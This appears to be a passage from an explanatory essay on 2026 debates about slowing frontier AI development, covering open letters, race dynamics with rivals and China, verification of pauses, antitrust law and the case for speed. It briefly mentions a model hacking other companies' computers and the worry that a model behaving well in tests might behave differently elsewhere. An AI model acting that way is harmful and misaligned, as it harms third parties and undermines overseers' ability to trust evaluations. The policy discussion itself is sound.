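Others inside leading laboratories had asked for this before Amodei. In the summer of 2026, laboratory employees and others signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for the ability to slow development later if it became too dangerous. The 2023 letter had called for an immediate stop.

Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* collected the arguments on both sides. Dean Ball, who helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan and later signed the letter, expected any slowdown to be temporary and to leave progress faster than it was at the time. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, another signatory, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40 per cent, though he called his numbers very approximate. His list of uses for the extra time included developing better ways to see what happens inside a model and giving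 independent auditors plenty of practice at overseeing AI companies. Most items on the list would take many months, so it is useful for judging whether a proposed delay is long enough.

In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against other AI, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). Given the stakes, he wrote, "racing forward at all costs seems absurd". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI. If such a body set a minimum testing time, a careful company could meet it without losing ground, but only if its rivals had to join.

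Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the companies to stop at once. In an August letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, he quoted their earlier commitments. OpenAI, for example, had promised that if a model reached its critical threshold, the company would "halt further development" until it had strong safeguards. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had just invoked that threshold for Astra and locked the model down, but that it was not interested in an extended pause. OpenAI continued only the Astra work that met its strictest security rules.

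### Would rivals and China slow down too?

The most common objection is that a company that slows down will only let someone else take the lead. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond described the American companies as caught in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down, but each does better by racing whatever the others do. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models' abilities the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, which is a reason to doubt that one company's restraint spreads quickly.

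The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that the companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma if the danger is great enough. Suppose that if a company slowed down alone, its chance of winning the race would fall from 50 to 30 per cent and the chance of a disaster would fall by 2 percentage points. It should then slow down only if it considers a disaster more than ten times as bad as losing. If the chance of a disaster fell by 10 points instead, the company should slow down if it considers a disaster more than twice as bad as losing. Irving also argued that once one laboratory stops, others can follow more easily.

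Irving thinks the danger has already reached that level. Mowshowitz wasn't convinced in August, but said he was much less confident than he had been two weeks earlier. The disagreement is mainly about how dangerous the models are. People who expect modest progress will see little reason to give up any of their lead.

Amodei relies on a different mechanism, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. This could spread easy measures such as publishing risk reports, but it is less likely to spread a six-week delay, which hurts a rival much more than losing a recruit does.

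An American law would not bind Chinese developers. According to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replies that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills on chips and export controls for that purpose. He also welcomed White House plans for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, although a hotline does not commit either side to slow down.

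This argument is more convincing for a single delay than for a permanent speed limit. A country with a six-month lead would still be about four and a half months ahead after a six-week pause. If it instead slowed its progress by 20 per cent indefinitely while its rival did not, the lead would disappear in 30 months. To prevent that, export controls would have to slow the rival by a similar amount, or the two countries would have to reach an agreement before then.

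### Verification and competition law

An agreement to slow down does little if the parties can break it secretly. After OpenAI's August halt, Liu reported that internet users had asked what evidence would show outsiders that the company had finished its security work. Some suspected that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such an excuse from a real safety pause.

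OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to stop. Its revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, which disappointed some investors, while Anthropic reported more than $11.5 billion for the second quarter. A company that wants to reassure investors about growth has cheaper ways to get good publicity than a halt, so this halt is a little less likely to have been purely cosmetic, though that reasoning does not help anyone verify the next one.

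Embedded evaluators are the most practical remedy for American companies, because with an employee's access they can see whether a training run has started. They also need to be free to report what they find. Verification between countries is harder, because governments are unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their best laboratories.

American antitrust law creates another difficulty. It restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint decision to delay new products could look like an attempt to limit what customers can buy. Each company can legally slow down by itself, which may be one reason companies announced all the delays of 2026 individually. A law that set the same waiting period for everyone would also avoid the problem.

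Hammond suggested a narrower solution based on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The companies would form a group to share safety practices, pay for independent evaluations, report incidents and enforce coordinated delays. He postponed the question of China because he thought the American companies would have to solve their own problem first.

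### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the AI industry police itself. When Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic was beating OpenAI and preparing to sell shares. A company in that position might benefit from rules that preserve the current ranking, and large companies can afford costly audits more easily than new ones. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan, which could mean that the plan is reasonable or that it would not hurt them much.

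Some of what Amodei asks for would also constrain Anthropic. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he says complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly caused. A company that only wanted to protect its position would be more likely to want a single weak national law and immunity. The objection is still a good reason for a public body to set the waiting period and decide which models it covers. Limiting the rules to the largest developers, as California does with its strictest requirements, would protect new companies better.

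### Are delays of weeks long enough?

The critics most worried about AI think the announced delays are too small. They include Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised the company's shorter tests in 2025. Mowshowitz calls the standard Anthropic sets for others "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company still encourages everyone else to race. When Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, a former employee who had resigned over safety, spoke to them, according to Nolan.

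Six weeks is long enough to repair known security faults, and Amodei says Anthropic has already found and fixed more than 18,000 in its internal systems. It might also be enough for a full round of outside tests. It is much too short to train a new group of independent auditors or to settle whether a model that behaves well in tests would behave well elsewhere.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has described other ways to pace development, and Mowshowitz singled out two of them. One would require a company to make a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe enough, before it could continue. The other would reserve a minimum share of computing power for safety research. Neither sets a fixed waiting period. A safety case requirement delays the company until it can show that the model is safe enough, but somebody has to judge the argument, and a company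 that judges its own will be tempted to accept a weak one. A fixed waiting period is much easier to enforce, but the company can let it run out without doing anything useful.

### The case for speed

President Trump and his administration have made the political case for moving fast. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. In July the administration argued in its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In December Trump signed an order against state AI laws, arguing that fifty different sets of rules would hold companies back.

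These arguments are stronger against slow or conflicting rules than against testing itself. A single federal testing period would address the complaint about fifty sets of rules, and a model that hacks other companies' computers does little to advance American leadership. The administration has also not always followed its own slogans. In 2026 it restricted one Anthropic model, asked OpenAI to limit early access to another, and signed the Accord.

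A delay can also lead to more deaths. Amodei, who wants to slow down, wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a new treatment would save 10,000 people a year, about 1,150 more people would die if it arrived six weeks later. But delaying a model by six weeks may delay a treatment by less, because clinical trials and manufacturing take years and a better model speeds up only part of the work.

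Pachocki's argument about defence is harder to answer with a general pause. If attackers will soon have powerful models anyway, delaying everyone leaves hospitals and banks less time to repair their systems. This mainly supports giving defenders early access, which a company can do while outside testers continue their work and the public waits, as OpenAI did for about two weeks with GPT-5.6.
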